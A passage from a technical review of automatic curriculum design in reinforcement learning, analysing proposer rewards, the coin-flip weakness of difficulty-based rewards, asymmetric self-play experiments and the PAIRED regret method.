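In practice the reward depends on the estimate s, not on p. For some formulas this makes little difference. The expected value of s(1 − s) is (1 − 1/n)·p(1 − p), so extra rollouts raise the curve slightly and leave the peak at 1/2. The straight-line reward also peaks at 1/2, by symmetry, but its peak is lower. With eight rollouts, the learnable task earns 0.73 on average instead of 1, because it earns the full reward only when the solver gets exactly four right, which happens 27% of the time.

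The cut-off reward is different, because a task that fails on every rollout earns nothing. With n rollouts instead of eight, the expected reward worked out earlier becomes

1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is highest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1)). The following figures are calculations from this formula, not experimental results.

| Rollouts, n | p with the highest expected reward | Expected reward at p = 1/2 | At p = 1/8 | At p = 1/50 |
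|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

With eight rollouts, the best task for the proposer is one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64, it is one that the solver gets right about one time in sixteen. When there are only a few rollouts, the solver usually fails all of them on a very hard task, so the task looks impossible and earns nothing. This sampling error keeps the difficulty down. A designer who increases n to make s more accurate therefore also pushes the proposer toward harder tasks.

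This causes little trouble if the solver also trains on groups of n rollouts. The solver fails every rollout on a task at the peak only 9% of the time for n = 8 and 1.5% for n = 64, so nearly every group gives it something to learn from. Problems arise when the reward uses many more rollouts than training does. With 64 rollouts behind the reward, a task that the solver gets right one time in fifty earns more than the learnable task. But if the solver trains on that task in groups of eight, 85% of the groups will contain no correct answer.

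With a band, the effect of more rollouts depends on the band's limits. R-Zero keeps a question if between three and seven of ten answers agree with the most common one. Applying the same limits to the number of correct answers would admit the learnable task 89% of the time and the hard task 12% of the time. With more rollouts, the hard task's chance of admission would fall toward zero, because its true success probability of 1/8 is below the lower limit. Florensa and colleagues' wider band includes 1/8, so with enough rollouts it would admit the hard task almost every time.

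### Tasks with random answers

Since the coin flip and the learnable task both have p = 1/2, any reward that depends only on the success rate is the same for both. Moving the reward's peak to a different success rate doesn't help, because a proposer can give a random task almost any success probability by choosing how many outcomes it has. If the reward peaked at p = 1/6, for example, predicting the roll of a die would earn the maximum.

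Genuine tasks also have a disadvantage under these rewards. To write one with p near 1/2, the proposer has to judge what the current solver can do, and it will often misjudge. A coin flip has p = 1/2 for any solver. If a proposer's genuine tasks are spread evenly from p = 0 to p = 1, they earn 1/6 on average under p(1 − p), and a coin flip earns 1/4. Under the straight-line reward they earn 1/2, and a coin flip earns 1. Since GRPO reinforces whatever scores above its group's average, it would favor the coin flip. The gap widens with practice. As the solver goes from 50% to 95% on the learnable task, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.05, while the coin flip stays at 0.25.

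The arguments for rewarding intermediate difficulty rely on assumptions that exclude the coin flip. Florensa and colleagues assume that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably. They call this reasonable for practical robotics, and their proposer can only choose positions, so it cannot propose a coin flip. Rutherford and colleagues make the same assumption in their informal argument when they treat 1 − p as the room for improvement. On the coin flip, no solver can do better than 1/2, so the room for improvement is zero. Bae and colleagues assume that the question and the answer together determine the reward. This assumption fails when the verifier flips a new coin for each attempt. Every answer then has the same expected reward, so the starting model is already optimal and the true divergence is 0, although the variance is at its maximum.

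Running the program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ would catch most coin flips, but not every task where the solver can only guess. For example, a program that prints whether the cryptographic hash of a long string is odd or even always gives the same output, but the solver still has to guess it. Training could teach the solver to remember the answer for that string. This would raise its success rate on the task and count as learning under the theories above, but the solver would be no better at the next string. If the program instead prints the last digit of the hash in base 16, the solver has a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing correctly, which is almost exactly the best success probability for the cut-off reward with 64 rollouts.

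*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains the 50% target as a match between the task and the model's capacity. Tasks that are too easy have no structure left to learn, and tasks that are too hard are noise to that model. This explanation works if the solver fails because it lacks some ability. It doesn't work for guessing a coin flip, where the solver succeeds 50% of the time but has nothing to learn.

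No one appears to have reported a proposer that learned to write random-answer tasks under one of these rewards, so it is unclear how much the weakness matters in practice. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the proposer already shows occasionally, and a language model asked to write a puzzle may seldom write one with a random answer. The proposer seems more likely to exploit the weakness through ambiguous questions. Huang and colleagues observe that very low agreement among R-Zero's answers often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, and their gate removes such questions. But a question with two equally natural readings could split the answers evenly, which would earn close to the full reward and pass the gate.

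The same difficulty appeared earlier in research on curiosity, where it is called the noisy TV problem. Some exploration methods reward an agent for reaching situations that it fails to predict. Such an agent can watch random static on a television indefinitely, because it can never predict the next frame. Static keeps prediction error high, much as a coin flip keeps the success rate at one half. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes a related problem with regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own. Randomness or hidden information can keep regret from falling, and regret then no longer indicates how much the learner could improve. The paper presents p(1 − p) as the leading alternative to regret, but p(1 − p) doesn't fall on a coin flip either.

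Campero and colleagues' survey of curiosity methods also includes some that reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty rather than for finding unpredictable outcomes. The agent would get no reward for watching static, since watching it makes the next frame no easier to predict. The equivalent for a proposer would be to compare the solver's success rate before and after it trains on a task. The rate would rise on the learnable task but stay at one half on the coin flip.

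## Setting a task by carrying it out first

If a solver fails a task on every attempt, its success rate doesn't show whether the task is impossible or just hard. One way to make sure a task is possible is to have the proposer do it first. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to train agents in simulated worlds. It calls the proposer Alice and the solver Bob.

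Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same body, each with a separate policy. Alice starts in state s₀, acts for a while and then chooses a stop action, which hands control to Bob. In a reversible environment, Bob has to return everything to s₀. In a resettable one, the simulator resets to s₀ and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. Bob's policy receives the target state as an input, so Alice never has to describe the task.

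When Bob has to repeat what Alice did, her own actions are one solution, so the task can't be impossible. When he has to undo it, a solution is guaranteed only if the environment is reversible. For example, if Alice drops from a ledge that the agent can't climb, Bob can't undo what she did.

### Rewards measured in time

Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes before stopping and t_B the number Bob takes to finish. The rewards are

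R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a constant that keeps these rewards on a similar scale to those of the outside task for which Bob is training. The two players share a limit of t_Max steps. If Bob fails, the rule sets t_B = t_Max − t_A, which is all the time that Alice left him.

Alice gets no reward if Bob is at least as quick as she was, so she has no incentive to set trivial tasks. If he fails, her reward is γ(t_Max − 2t_A), or zero if that is negative. With a limit of 30 steps, this is γ(30 − 2t_A), so she gets nothing for a failed task that took her 15 steps or more.

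| Steps Alice takes | Bob's time, counted as | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20γ |
| 10 | 20 | 10γ |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

Alice therefore earns the most from the shortest task that Bob can't do. She also earns something when he succeeds but takes more steps than she did. If he needs 12 steps for a task she did in 5, she gets 7γ. As Bob masters the short tasks, she has to set longer ones. A proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures would have no such reason to start with short tasks.

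### The equilibrium argument

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that Bob learns the fastest route between any two states if the players in this game reach an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve alone.

1. Alice earns nothing. If she earned something on a task, Bob must have taken longer than she did. He could then have done better by taking the fastest route, so the pair wasn't in equilibrium.
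2. Bob takes the fastest route on every task. Suppose he is slower than necessary on one of them. If Alice ever set that task, he could improve by speeding up, so she must never set it. But then she could start setting it, take the fastest route herself and earn a reward, which again contradicts the equilibrium.

The argument assumes finitely many states and deterministic transitions, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes tabular policies, which store separate action probabilities for every pair of current state and target, so Bob can speed up one route without slowing another. The environment must be resettable or perfectly reversible, and the starting states must cover all of it. The players must also be capable of global optimization, meaning they can switch to any better policy, however different from the current one.

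Policy-gradient training doesn't satisfy the last assumption, because it changes policies in small steps. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that Bob then becomes fast only on tasks that Alice already sets with some probability, and nothing guarantees that she will set the others. Her reward favors setting the single highest-reward task over setting a wide range of tasks. There are also no guarantees when neural networks replace the tables.

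Imperfect reversibility causes a different problem. If the way back from some state is much longer than the way there, Alice can keep earning reward from that one trip even after Bob has learned the fastest way back, so she may set no other task.

The coin-flip problem returns when transitions are random, because Alice's demonstration shows that a result is possible but not that anyone can produce it reliably. Suppose that pressing a button turns a lamp red or green at random. Alice presses it once and stops, and Bob has to produce the same color. He needs two presses on average, so Alice earns about γ per round indefinitely, and Bob can't do anything to improve.

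The argument also leaves out the time limit, t_Max. With a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns nothing for a journey that takes her 15 steps or more, even if Bob fails it, so an equilibrium could leave Bob slow on long journeys. To prevent this, t_Max would have to be more than twice the number of steps in the longest journey when it is made by its fastest route.

### The hallway and the maze

Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tested the method in a setting close to the theory, a hallway of 25 positions. They used tabular policies and allowed at most 30 steps. Bob had to return to Alice's starting position during self-play, and to get from one random position to another in the test.

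They compared self-play with ordinary policy-gradient training, with an exploration bonus for visiting rarely seen positions, and with a random Alice who stepped left or right with equal probability until time ran out. The random Alice helped at first but eventually held Bob back, because thirty random steps typically end about five positions from the start, so he never saw long journeys. The trained Alice also began with easy tasks, since her policy started out random, but she made them longer as Bob improved. Self-play learned much faster than ordinary training and about as well as the exploration bonus.

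The second test used MazeBase, a grid world with a light switch, a door and a switch that opens it. In the target task, the agent starts in the dark and has to turn on the light, open the door, go through it and reach a flag. Self-play episodes, which had no flag, made up 20% of training. The agent learned the target task much faster with self-play than without it or with a random Alice. In one run, Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two or three. The random Alice never touched more than one.

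These comparisons count episodes of the target task but not self-play episodes. They show that Bob needed less outside reward, but they don't show whether training took less computation overall.

The benefit also depended on how closely self-play resembled the target task. When the light was initially off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. Because the light usually started on, undoing Alice's changes often meant turning it back on, as the target task required. Repeating her changes gave Bob little practice at that. Alice's reward doesn't depend on the target task, so it can't correct such a mismatch.

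### How Alice gets stuck

In another experiment, Alice and Bob controlled a simulated worm that swims by bending two joints. Alice usually stopped in the same direction from the starting point, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Even so, in the target task of eating green apples and avoiding bombs, the worm started earning reward sooner than with two other exploration methods, though its final reward was about the same as with one of them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest widening the range of tasks by training several Alices and penalizing them for adopting the same policy.

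Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious failure in a G-shaped maze. Alice started at the goal and moved away, and Bob had to return from wherever she stopped. Bob learned faster than with uniformly random starting points, but he never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the maze.

They trace this partly to the form of Alice's policy. She chose her movements from a single bell curve, as is common when actions are continuous, which tends to settle on one direction. The other cause is that Bob sometimes improves faster than Alice. Suppose she has learned to stop six steps away because Bob could return from only five. If he then learns to return from 12 steps away at her speed, she gets no reward for stopping at six steps, or at seven or eight. Only a jump to 13 or more would earn a reward, and small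 changes to her policy won't produce that jump, so she keeps setting tasks that are now easy. Allen and Stäblein's Countdown proposer may have got stuck in the same way.

Florensa and colleagues reproduced the effect with an artificial Bob who could return from anywhere within a fixed circle. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on a small area just outside the circle. When they enlarged the circle to include that area, her reward fell to zero and she stayed where she was. They doubt that adding randomness to her policy or restarting it would help in realistic cases, where she would need to learn behavior as complex as Bob's to find something he can't do.

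Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, "which is unlikely to happen in practice". They attached it to a citation of the Goal GAN paper by Florensa and colleagues, but that paper refers readers to the reverse-curriculum work for the limits of asymmetric self-play. The sudden jump matches the artificial-Bob test in the reverse-curriculum work. The reply is fair for that test, because the researchers enlarged the circle by hand, but it doesn't explain the maze result, where Bob learned in the ordinary way and Alice still got stuck.

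In later experiments, Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022, *It Takes Four to Tango*) also found that Alice settled on a narrow set of tasks. They gave her one point whenever Bob failed to reach the position where she stopped, and her proposals converged on a single corner of the space. Bob learned to reach that corner but did badly on new goals. The proposals became more varied when Alice instead received the negative of Bob's reward at every step, which gave her feedback even when he succeeded. This suggests that sparse reward caused much of the problem. Her goals still tended to cluster against the walls, because she could propose only what she had learned to reach. Du and colleagues were comparing asymmetric self-play with their own competing method, which separates proposing from demonstrating and rewards proposers for the difference in performance between two solvers.

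### OpenAI's robot arm

*Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the method to a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and Bob must reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Alice sets up to five goals per episode. If Bob fails one, she continues to set goals, but the rest count as failures. In 20% of games, each player faces an earlier version of the other, which makes training more stable and helps prevent forgetting.

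This version drops the time terms. Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails to achieve it. A goal is invalid if no object has moved or if one has fallen off the table, and an invalid goal ends the episode. Alice loses 3 points if an object lies outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see.

| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, inside the area | 6 | 1 |
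| Valid, outside the area | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid | 0, Bob has no turn | 0, Bob has no turn |

Despite the penalty, Alice can sometimes earn more by setting goals outside the area. If Bob fails a fraction q of the goals inside the area, Alice earns an average of 1 + 5q for each. She earns 3 for a goal outside the area that he always fails, which is more whenever q is below 0.4. So as Bob gets better at goals inside the area, Alice has more incentive to set goals outside it. This follows from the published rewards, but Plappert and colleagues don't report that Alice exploited it.

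Bob also learns by imitation. Whenever he fails a goal, the system treats Alice's actions as a demonstration and trains him to make those actions more likely, so he can learn even when he has never solved a task. It leaves out the goals he achieved, since Alice may have reached them clumsily or by accident. It also limits how much each imitation update can change his policy.

Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on tasks he hadn't trained on, such as pushing, flipping, lifting or stacking one or two blocks. He learned all of them with the full method but failed completely without imitation. Imitating Alice on every goal, including those he had already achieved, made his learning unstable on the flipping task. Using one goal per episode instead of five made learning slower and less stable.

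The researchers also trained policies directly on a mixture of the test tasks, which should have been an advantage. A policy trained without a curriculum made no progress. One hand-designed curriculum gradually increased the distance between each block and its goal, and its policy learned only to push and flip a single block. Another gradually added more lifting and stacking, and its policy learned nothing. A policy trained on both curricula combined still couldn't lift or stack. Alice, by contrast, proposed goals that nobody had designed, including a tower that the robot had to keep balanced with a joint of its arm.

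A larger version trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes. Bob could then do many unfamiliar tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as setting a table. Bob still had trouble trapping rolling balls, assembling a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks.

Plappert and colleagues also tried a time-based reward for Alice like the one from 2017 and got very similar results. The preference for short tasks therefore made little difference here, although Sukhbaatar and colleagues thought it kept tasks within Bob's reach. Imitation may be the reason, since it lets Bob learn even from tasks well beyond his current ability. The method needs a simulator because Bob has to start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice.

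### From simulation to a real robot

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used asymmetric self-play as a first stage of training. Alice and Bob moved a single cube, and Alice received the same 1-point and 5-point rewards. Bob's policy consisted of four basic behaviors and a controller that blended them. The researchers then froze the behaviors and trained a new controller for each later task.

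Bob's original policy did well on tasks that resembled self-play, moving the cube to targets in the air 94% of the time. But it never succeeded when a wall stood in the way, and it succeeded only 27% of the time when the target was inside a box. With new controllers, the same frozen behaviors succeeded 98% of the time on both. The comparison shows a limit of the method, since Alice could set only tasks that her own environment allowed, and it had no walls or boxes. It doesn't show that Bob's original training was poor, because the new controllers had practiced these tasks and he hadn't. With the gripper locked shut, even a new controller succeeded only 52% of the time, because the behaviors relied on grasping.

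On a real robot, with no further training, the system succeeded in 83% of 103 trials over an enlarged area and in 59% of 36 trials with a wall.

### When Alice has an unfair advantage

A task that Alice can do isn't necessarily one that Bob can do, though in the systems above they have the same body and start from the same state. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher and student whose situations differ more. The teacher controls some of the cars in a traffic scene and tries to make the student's cars crash. It then has to drive every car itself without a collision, to show that the crashes were avoidable. Its reward is the number of student cars that crash, minus the number that crash in its own demonstration, plus a term for realistic driving.

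Because the teacher controls all the cars in the demonstration, it can coordinate them. It could drive the other cars aggressively against the student and then gently against itself, and so "solve" a scene that the student could not have survived. Zhang and colleagues prove an equilibrium result similar to the one from 2017, but their proof assumes that the student can improve by copying the teacher. The student can't do this if the teacher's solution depends on controlling the other cars.

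They made two changes to prevent this. One replays the hostile cars' movements during the demonstration, so that teacher and student face the same scene. The other splits the teacher into an adversary and a separate demonstrator, which has the same architecture as the student and no access to the adversary's targets.

The full method produced fewer collisions than any of five other training methods, in both ordinary traffic and hand-designed dangerous scenes. Removing parts of it shows why solvable tasks matter.

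| Version | Collisions in dangerous scenes | Collisions in ordinary highway traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.8% | 0% |
| No reward for solvable scenes | 2.1% | 1.75% |
| Neither fairness change | 1.3% | 0.29% |

Without the reward for solvable scenes, the student crashed less often in dangerous scenes but more often in ordinary traffic, where it made extreme, unnecessary evasive maneuvers. Dropping both fairness changes had a similar but milder effect, because the teacher then overestimated how solvable its scenes were. So impossible tasks can waste training time and also teach habits that make the solver worse at ordinary tasks. A test with only dangerous scenes would have missed this.

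Some recent work keeps the names Alice and Bob but no longer has Alice demonstrate the task. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Bob is an AI system that writes and revises a robot's control program. Alice is a language model that reads the program, looks for weaknesses and proposes altered scenes or related tasks without attempting them. Among related tasks that the program fails, she prefers the one that seems to need the smallest change to the code. She also uses scores for how much Bob improved on earlier proposals to guide her later choices. Average success on related tasks was 11.7% without Alice and 62.8% with her. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) keeps the demonstration and applies it to language models. Its proposer works through its own task first, and the state it reaches becomes the standard for checking the solver's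 attempt.

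## Rewarding the gap between two solvers

In asymmetric self-play, Alice can set only tasks that she has learned to do herself, in a world that somebody else built. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, in which the proposer builds a new environment but never plays in it. Two separate networks, the solvers, play in it, and the proposer's reward is the difference between their scores.

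### Environments with free parameters

An ordinary reinforcement-learning environment has states, actions, a reward function, a rule for what the solver can observe and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters, which the transitions also depend on:

T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. Fixing the parameters at some value θ gives one complete environment. In a maze, θ sets the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point. The parameters can also change at every time step, for example when θ is a force pushing on a robot's joints.

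Unsupervised environment design is the problem of choosing θ so that the current solver keeps learning. A solution is a rule that takes the solver's policy and returns a probability distribution over θ.

The simplest rule is to choose θ at random, whatever the policy. In a maze this scatters blocks across the grid, and the solver can usually walk around them. A long corridor needs many blocks in the right places, which almost never happens by chance. Random mazes also don't get harder as the solver improves.

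Another rule chooses the θ that gives the solver the lowest return (the total reward over an episode). In a maze, the easiest way to do this is to wall off the goal, which makes the task impossible, like the hash task.

Dennis and colleagues connect these rules to old principles for deciding when probabilities are unknown. Random choice treats every environment as equally likely. Minimizing the solver's return corresponds to maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst case. A third principle, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in an environment is the best achievable return there minus the return the policy gets.

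Two of their examples show how the principles differ. In the first, policy A scores 0 in both of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin picks A, because 0 is better than −1. Minimax regret picks B, because B's largest regret is only 1 and A's is 100. In the second example, one policy scores 75 in all five environments. Each of five other policies scores 0 in one environment, a different one for each policy, and 100 in the other four. These five policies have a higher average score, 80 compared with 75. Minimax regret picks the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25, while that of each other policy is 100.

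### One round of PAIRED

Computing regret exactly would require the best possible policy for every environment, so PAIRED uses a second solver as a substitute. One round goes as follows.

1. The proposer, which the original work calls the adversary, chooses θ. In the maze it places the starting point, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.
2. The protagonist, the solver that the designers want to train, plays the environment several times.
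3. The antagonist, a second solver with its own weights, plays the same environment several times.
4. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.
5. The proposer and the antagonist each receive this number as a reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks then update.

Both solvers get full marks on a trivial maze and zero on a maze whose goal is walled off, so the difference between their scores is zero in both cases. The proposer gets a reward only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, which also proves that a better score was possible.

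The two solvers can also train on their own returns, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED that way. The antagonist's score doesn't depend on what the protagonist does, so subtracting it from the protagonist's return works like a baseline, adding noise but leaving the protagonist's average update unchanged. Dennis and colleagues found that solvers trained on their own returns learned to solve longer mazes, but the settings that did best on their test mazes used regret.

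### Why speed matters

Many mazes could separate the two solvers, and the reward function determines which of them pays the proposer most. In the maze experiments, a solver that reaches the goal after M steps, out of a maximum of T, scores

1 − 0.9 · M/T

and a solver that never reaches it scores 0. Suppose T is 250 and the protagonist fails two mazes. The antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 125. The proposer earns 0.91 for the short maze and 0.55 for the long one. It therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, and difficulty rises as the protagonist improves, much as it did with Alice's time-based reward.

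With a speed bonus this large, the proposer can earn more from an easy maze that the protagonist already solves, though slowly, than from a very long one that the protagonist can't solve. If the antagonist needs all 250 steps to solve a maze that the protagonist fails, the proposer earns only 0.1. It would earn 0.144 for a simple maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps and the protagonist in 50.

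The large speed bonus also means that one of the guarantees doesn't apply. Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that some single policy can do this, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. In the maze, successes score between 0.1 and about 1 and failures score 0, so the gap is 0.1 and the spread is about 0.9. The guarantee would apply if the speed bonus were less than half of the full reward.

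### The minimax-regret theorem

The main theorem assumes that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own policy. It also assumes that the proposer and antagonist couldn't increase the regret even by changing their policies together. Under these conditions, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest possible regret.

The proof treats the proposer and antagonist as one player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum. In any equilibrium of such a game, each player's strategy gives it the best result it can guarantee. For the protagonist, that result is the smallest worst-case regret.

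The joint assumption is necessary. Suppose both solvers can do only trivial mazes and the proposer builds only trivial mazes. If the proposer alone switches to harder ones, both solvers fail and it still earns zero. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve harder mazes, because it never gets any. The protagonist already solves every maze it gets. This is a Nash equilibrium in which all the problems are easy. The proposer and antagonist could escape it only if the proposer built harder mazes and the antagonist learned to solve them at the same time.

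Without the joint assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. As with asymmetric self-play, nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Mazes and a hopping robot

The first experiments used a grid with 169 free squares. The proposer could place up to 50 walls, and each solver saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a minimax proposer, which earns the negative of the protagonist's return. As PAIRED trained, its mazes had more walls and longer routes to the goal. Its solvers completed longer routes than solvers trained by the other methods.

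They then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by hand. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds, and each resulting solver attempted each maze ten times.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax proposer | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five separately trained solvers, and attempts by the same solver aren't independent. One solver that always succeeded would contribute 20 percentage points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that PAIRED does better on hard mazes than they are for the exact percentages. On easier tests, such as a grid of four rooms, the methods' success rates were closer.

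The result also depended on how the proposer placed objects. In another version, the proposer went through the squares in order and chose what to put in each one. The solvers then completed routes averaging only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained proposer of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, which neither solver can learn from. Giving impossible tasks zero reward removes the incentive to build them, but a proposer that starts out building only impossible tasks gets zero for every one, so its rewards don't show what to change.

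The second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The proposer applied extra forces to the robot's joints, and the limit on these forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. After that, the minimax proposer drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's proposer made the task harder but left it possible. When Dennis and colleagues later varied the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, the PAIRED-trained policy performed better than the minimax-trained one.

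### The estimator and the coin flip

PAIRED doesn't simply subtract one average score from another. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as

(antagonist's best run) − (protagonist's average run).

This causes trouble with the coin-flip task, where the true regret is zero because no solver can beat one half. Suppose the antagonist makes four attempts. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.9375, and the protagonist's average is expected to be 0.5. The expected estimate is therefore

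0.9375 − 0.5 = 0.4375,

or about 0.44. This is a calculation from the formula and assumes four runs. It isn't a result from an experiment.

More generally, if both solvers succeed with probability p and the antagonist makes n attempts, the expected estimate is 1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected proposer reward in Absolute Zero has the same formula, even though that method uses only one solver. The table applies the formula to the five made-up tasks, with n = 4. The last column instead assumes that the antagonist has fully mastered the learnable and hard tasks.

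| Task | True regret | Expected estimate, equally good solvers | Expected estimate, antagonist has mastered what it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.875 | 0.29 | 0.875 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random answer | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

When the solvers are equally good, the coin flip earns as much as the learnable task and more than the hard one. With a strong antagonist, the learnable task earns slightly more than the coin flip. The problem gets worse as the number of attempts n grows, because the expected estimate for the coin flip approaches 0.5.

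The estimator is safer in a maze, where the same moves always lead to the same place. An antagonist that gets lucky there could repeat its moves and succeed again, so its best run can never beat the best possible policy, and on average the estimate doesn't exceed the true regret. A lucky guess on a coin flip can't be repeated reliably. The maze experiments therefore don't test this weakness, and someone would need to re-examine the estimator before using it on programs or games with random outcomes.

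Subtracting the two averages would reduce the expected estimate for the coin flip to zero. But the best maze runs also replaced negative estimates with zero, which biases them upward. With four attempts per solver, this change would raise the expected difference in averages on the coin flip from zero to 0.14, and the original estimator's expected value from 0.44 to 0.47. One benefit of the original estimator's upward bias is that it still gives the proposer credit when both solvers are equally good at the learnable task, whereas the difference in averages gives the proposer nothing to learn from.

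### When the antagonist is too weak

In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained solvers to fill in forms and move between pages. Their proposer assembled websites from 40 ready-made components, such as text boxes and menus. The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. Early in training the two solvers scored almost the same, so the regret was close to zero and gave the proposer very little information. If the antagonist stops improving later in training, the protagonist catches up with it, and the proposer then has no incentive to build anything harder.

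Their first repair, Flexible PAIRED, treats whichever solver does better on a website as the antagonist. With scores R₁ and R₂, the proposer earns

max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2,

which equals half the absolute difference between the scores. If one solver stalls, the other can still overtake it and the reward becomes positive again. Their second repair encourages the proposer to use fewer components while the solvers are failing and more once they succeed. With both repairs, the solvers completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on websites they hadn't trained on.

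Dennis and colleagues had tried the flexible version in mazes, where it did worse than the original. They point out that the proposer can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing, so the theorem's assumption that the two coordinate fails. That may explain the maze result, but not why the flexible version helped on websites. Perhaps the lack of an early signal was the bigger obstacle there. The flexible reward doesn't solve the coin-flip problem either. If each solver makes one guess, their scores differ half the time, so the proposer earns 0.25 on average.

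### Narrow proposals and a protagonist that falls behind

PAIRED's proposer is hard to train. It makes dozens of choices to build a maze before it receives a single reward, and that reward doesn't show which wall mattered. Both solvers also change during training, so the same maze can earn a different reward later. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies two resulting failures.

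In the first, the proposer settles on a narrow set of designs. The entropy of its choices collapsed before training ended. In one set of experiments, its mazes had fewer and fewer walls during training, and the protagonist did poorly on the test mazes. The reward for a trivial maze is still zero, so this drift seems to come more from poor exploration than from the incentive.

The second failure occurred in a car-racing game, where the proposer draws the track. The antagonist learned to drive early and the protagonist didn't. The proposer then made the tracks simpler, but the protagonist kept failing on them while the antagonist kept doing well. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive around a simple round track. The reward encouraged the proposer to offer easy tasks that only the antagonist could do, and it did. But the theory assumes that the protagonist will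 eventually learn those tasks. Since it didn't, the gap between the two solvers remained, and the proposer had no incentive to change the tasks. Unlike Allen and Stäblein's Countdown proposer, this one got stuck while earning a good reward.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main fixes. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the networks for varying their choices. The other was behavioral cloning, which trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, much as OpenAI's Bob imitated Alice after failing. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The table gives average scores on unfamiliar racetracks and success rates on unfamiliar mazes. The last column shows results for the strongest method they tested that selects or edits randomly generated environments instead of training a proposer.

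| Training environment | PAIRED | With entropy bonus | Bonus and one-way imitation | Bonus and two-way imitation | Selecting or editing random environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, score | 26 | 498 | 386 | 641 | 531 |
| Mazes with a budget of 25 walls | 24% | 45% | 59% | 39% | 64% |
| Mazes with up to 60 walls | 21% | 52% | 47% | 45% | 61% |

The entropy bonus helped in every environment, but imitation gave mixed results. Two-way imitation was best in the racing game. In both kinds of maze, it reduced success when added to the bonus and did worse than plain PAIRED without it. One likely reason is that the protagonist wasn't far behind the antagonist in the mazes with 25 walls, so there was less to gain by copying. A designer would have to test which combination of these repairs suited the environment.

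Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the trained proposer with random edits to earlier environments, but still scored them by the gap between the two solvers. This did better than plain PAIRED in a task with a simulated two-legged walker. In the mazes it did worse than a trained proposer with the entropy bonus, so training the proposer wasn't the only problem.

### Recent uses of regret

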